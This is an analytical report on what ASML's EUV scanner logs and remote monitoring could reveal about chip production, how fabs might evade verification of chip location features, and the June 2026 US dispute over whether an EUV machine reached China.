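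That would be much harder to do to Nvidia, because the resulting shortage would hurt the same American cloud companies that a cut in ASML's service would hurt.

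## What ASML's machines can show about the chips printed on them

A government that threatened TSMC's supply from ASML would need a way to tell whether TSMC was keeping its promises. EUV scanners log their operations in detail, and ASML has a remote connection to them. A government could use that data to estimate how many wafers a fab had printed and to notice when a machine went offline, but it would learn almost nothing about whether the finished chips had a working governance feature.

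### What a scanner records and what ASML receives

Before printing a layer, a scanner measures the height of the wafer's surface and finds the alignment marks from earlier layers. It reads a label on the photomask to confirm that the right mask is loaded, then exposes the wafer one rectangular field at a time. The log for each wafer typically includes the time, the settings, the mask's identifier, the dose (the light energy reaching each square centimetre), alignment errors and any faults. Adding up the entries gives the number of wafers exposed and the scanner's running time.

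The scanner's log doesn't have to include the customer's name. The foundry's factory software controls what the scanner prints and matches each batch of wafers to a product. An inspector with only the log might see that a mask was used to print 25 wafers but not know whether the chips were Nvidia's or Apple's.

ASML also sells software that pools data from scanners and measuring machines. ASML's *Data science jobs* says that its machines produce several terabytes of data a day and that the datasets are "almost always incomplete".

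Much less is publicly known about which data leave the factory. *A World Wide Secure Web* (Gerhardt, 2025) reports that ASML has used a remote connection service called secureWISE since 2005, and that the service supports all of ASML's equipment. Customers have a good reason to allow the connection, because ASML's *Customer support* estimates that a stopped machine can cost them thousands of euros a minute. ASML uses diagnostic data to predict faults and schedule maintenance before a machine stops.

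ASML also seems to receive some production totals. It reported that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its High-NA scanners by the end of 2025. The figure could have come from the machines or from the customers.

ASML doesn't appear to have published a list of the records it receives, so outsiders can't tell whether those records include mask identifiers, settings or logs of individual wafers. Foundries have strong reasons to withhold this information. The settings show how a foundry prints a difficult layer, and the number of wafers printed with each mask shows how well a customer's product is selling. ASML serves TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and it warns investors that mistakes and misconduct by its staff and its suppliers' staff have already led to data breaches.

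If ASML had to pass its maintenance data to a government, a foundry could restrict ASML's connection to the machines. Repairs would take longer, but the foundry might prefer that to having officials read its logs. ASML would then also have less data for its ordinary work.

### From exposures to chips

The basic calculation is:

working dies = wafers per hour × running hours ÷ EUV exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield

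The NXE:3800E is specified at 220 wafers an hour, but its real speed depends on the dose. ASML (2023) reported 185 wafers an hour for an older model at 30 millijoules per square centimetre. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. If half of that time is exposure, a layer that needs twice the dose takes about 25 seconds, and the speed falls to 147 wafers an hour.

A year has 8,760 hours, but a scanner spends some of them under repair or waiting for wafers. Foundries don't publish how many EUV exposures each wafer needs or what share of their dies work, so the table uses illustrative ranges for both. It assumes AI dies of 800 square millimetres, of which about 64 fit on a wafer.

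| One scanner for one year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wafers per hour | 150 | 190 | 220 |
| Share of the year spent printing | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Total exposures of a wafer | 0.85m | 1.33m | 1.73m |
| EUV exposures per finished wafer | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Finished wafers | 34,000 | 67,000 | 116,000 |
| Yield | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Working dies | 1.1m | 2.8m | 5.9m |

A wafer usually passes through several scanners, so these figures are one scanner's share of a fab's output. At two dies per processor, that share is between 550,000 and 3 million processors a year. Someone who knew only that the scanner existed could infer little beyond this range.

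Scanner data would narrow the range considerably. Starting from the middle case:

| What the inspector knows | Working dies | High estimate ÷ low estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The scanner's model | 1.1m to 5.9m | 5.4 |
| Its total exposures | 1.7m to 4.5m | 2.7 |
| Also which layer each mask prints | 2.1m to 3.4m | 1.6 |
| Also the yield | 2.8m | 1 |

An inspector can use mask identifiers to pick one layer and count how many wafers received it. The inspector would still have to subtract test wafers, and wafers that the foundry stripped and printed again after a mistake. Yield data comes from test equipment, so the scanner can't supply the last row.

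The calculation also assumes that the scanner prints only AI processors. A standard EUV scanner can expose a field of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, which holds one large AI die or six phone dies of 11 by 13 millimetres. The log could show a rectangle of almost the same size for both. The inspector would need the foundry's records to find out which masks were for AI chips.

Intel can now print certain layers of its 18A process on either a standard EUV scanner or a newer High-NA one, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). An inspector who counted exposures of one of those layers only on standard scanners would miss the wafers exposed on High-NA scanners.

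Even a count accurate to within 1% would leave room for cheating. In the middle case, 1% is about 670 wafers, enough for nearly 14,000 processors. That is far more than the roughly 760 H100s at which the US licence rule for overseas data centres begins.

### Two scanners with the same records

Two scanners in the same fab could print the same AI accelerator for the same designer, at the same speed and dose and with equally good alignment. Even so, the accelerators from one scanner could respond to location checks while those from the other do not.

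This could happen in several ways. Test equipment might have burnt a fuse that disabled the location block on the second batch, or the designer might have shipped that batch with different firmware. In both cases the masks are identical, and the change happens after the wafers leave the scanner.

Someone could also have removed a wire from the layout. That would require a new mask, but the scanner identifies masks by their labels, and the foundry could give the new mask the same label as the original. One missing wire among billions would not noticeably change the dose or alignment. If the wire was in one of the coarser upper layers, a DUV machine would have printed that layer, and the EUV scanner would never have held the altered mask.

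Two different mask identifiers would give an inspector a reason to ask questions. But foundries make duplicate masks, replace damaged ones and correct design errors, so most differences would have an innocent explanation.

### What else an inspector would need

#### Design files

The layout would show whether the location block was present and connected, if the inspector had the tools and skill to trace it through tens of billions of transistors. The inspector would also see most of what makes Nvidia's chip valuable, along with standard circuit elements that TSMC developed for its process. Nvidia might let a trusted laboratory in the United States examine the layout, but it would be very unlikely to let in inspectors whose government was sponsoring a competitor.

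#### Masks

An inspection machine can scan a mask and compare it with a file, which would reveal a missing wire. However, the mask carries a distorted version of the chip's layout. Light blurs fine shapes, so chipmakers use software sold by ASML and others to distort the pattern in advance and make it print correctly. The inspector would need the distorted version, which reveals how the foundry compensates for the limits of its process and could teach a rival foundry a lot.

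Inspectors would also have to know that the foundry was using the mask it had shown them. If they sealed an identifier onto each approved mask, they could check the scanner's logs to see when the foundry used that mask and whether it had loaded any others. The scanner would need a reader that could distinguish the original identifier from a copy.

#### Finished chips

Testing finished chips is the most direct way to find out whether a feature works. If a share *f* of the chips lack it and an inspector tests *n* chips at random, then:

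chance of finding at least one bad chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are bad, testing 60 gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 percent are bad, the same chance requires testing about 300. Both samples are small for a product that sells in the hundreds of thousands. A test that only sends the chip a location challenge also exposes very few secrets, far fewer than cutting the chip open would.

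The inspector has to take the sample at random after final testing and packaging, when the foundry may no longer have the chips. Even then, a later firmware update could turn the feature off.

#### Staff in the factory

Resident inspectors could watch masks arrive, choose the samples themselves and check that the logs matched what the machines were doing, so they would be hard to deceive for long. But they would also see which customers were ordering more, which new processes were having trouble and how the foundry organised its production. TSMC works for companies that compete with one another, and its business depends on keeping each company's plans from the others.

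If chips are required to include location verification, testing a random sample of finished chips would probably give a government the most evidence of compliance for the least intrusion. These tests don't require any data from ASML.

### The dispute of June 2026

ASML's monitoring became a political issue when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's leaders in meetings that he was concerned an EUV machine had reached China. Bloomberg reported the meetings on 19 June 2026. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML had responded to a meeting in April by circulating a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China".

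According to the document, 314 EUV machines were in use and 26 had been decommissioned, with none in China. It also said that ASML could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers couldn't move a machine without ASML's help. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in an interview some weeks earlier that every machine was either with a monitored customer or had been dismantled and returned to ASML (Loizos, 2026, *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*).

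The officials offered no public evidence of a complete machine in China. Several told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML had exported components and special transport equipment related to EUV. ASML also denied this and told Reuters that it had never sent China "any component, module or equipment specially designed" for an EUV machine (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) notes that Washington had raised such suspicions before without producing evidence, and that ASML had to prove a negative.

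In early July the Dutch trade minister said his government wasn't investigating. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, people briefed on the American claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought China was very unlikely to have obtained a complete machine, but some thought parts could have reached it through ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

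ASML's tracking is good evidence against the claim that a complete machine was shipped to China. If a customer had shipped one of the 314 working scanners there, ASML should have noticed the lost connection, and its engineers should have noticed an empty space in the fab. The machine would also have needed parts and expert maintenance to keep running. The Tom's Hardware article *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* adds that the only EUV scanner SMIC ever bought is still in the Netherlands.

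The evidence is weaker for the 26 decommissioned machines. A dismantled scanner is already disconnected, so ASML would have to show where the pieces went. Remote monitoring also can't account for a spare mirror that a supplier sold elsewhere, or for a machine that China built itself.

All the tracking records come from ASML, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Outsiders can only roughly check its total of 340 machines against published sales. ASML had shipped 190 scanners by March 2023, and adding its sales for 2024 and 2025 brings the count to 282. That leaves 58 for the rest of 2023 and the first part of 2026, which is plausible. But the figures don't cover exactly the same models, and the comparison is too rough to detect one missing machine.

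A physical inventory would be more convincing. Independent inspectors could visit the few companies that own EUV scanners, check 314 serial numbers and examine what remains of the other 26 machines. That would largely settle whether a complete ASML machine was missing. Accounting for parts would take much longer, because each scanner has about 100,000.

ASML's account, even if entirely correct, covers only where the machines are and whether they are running normally. A scanner in Taiwan that printed chips for a disguised Chinese buyer would stay connected and raise no alarm. In the years when TSMC was making dies for Sophgo, this tracking would have shown TSMC's scanners where they were supposed to be.

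### Monitoring fabs under an international agreement

Al Ramiah and colleagues want inspectors to check fabs' production reports. They compare this kind of verification to a tax audit, which looks for violations after they occur. Their proposal draws on the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons, and includes tracking critical equipment as well as chips.

The nuclear comparison suggests a sensible role for scanner data. Nuclear inspectors can't be everywhere, so they use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved material between visits. Data from scanners could do a similar job in fabs:

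- ASML's list of machines would tell inspectors which sites to visit and help them notice an undeclared fab that had bought EUV scanners.
- If an agreement required a fab to stop production entirely, running scanners would be clear evidence of a breach. This would be much less clear in a fab that was still allowed to make phone chips.
- Inspectors could compare the number of wafers a foundry reported for an AI chip with the number on which its scanners had printed one of that chip's layers.

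The second and third uses need more trustworthy data than ASML's maintenance connection was designed to provide. A foundry could alter a log before sending it, and a country checking fabs might not want to rely on a Dutch company that does business with them. Each scanner could instead sign its records cryptographically and send inspectors only weekly totals for each mask. The foundry could see what was leaving its network, and its settings would stay private. ASML would have to build this into the machines, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had tampered with them.

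China would be the largest gap because it makes AI chips with DUV machines, which a system that covered only EUV would miss. ASML's remote connection also supports its DUV scanners, but the number of Chinese fabs that allow it isn't public. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* cites a report by The Information that China is also starting to make its own immersion DUV machines, with plans for five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, so the Chinese machines would be a small part of the total at first, but ASML would have no data from them. An agreement that included China would need its own inspectors in Chinese fabs.

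A government that ordered ASML to stop servicing TSMC's scanners would also lose its view of them, just when it needed to know whether TSMC had started to comply. TSMC lets ASML connect to the scanners because the connection helps keep them running. After such an order, TSMC would have little reason to leave the connection open, and some reason to fear a remote shutdown.
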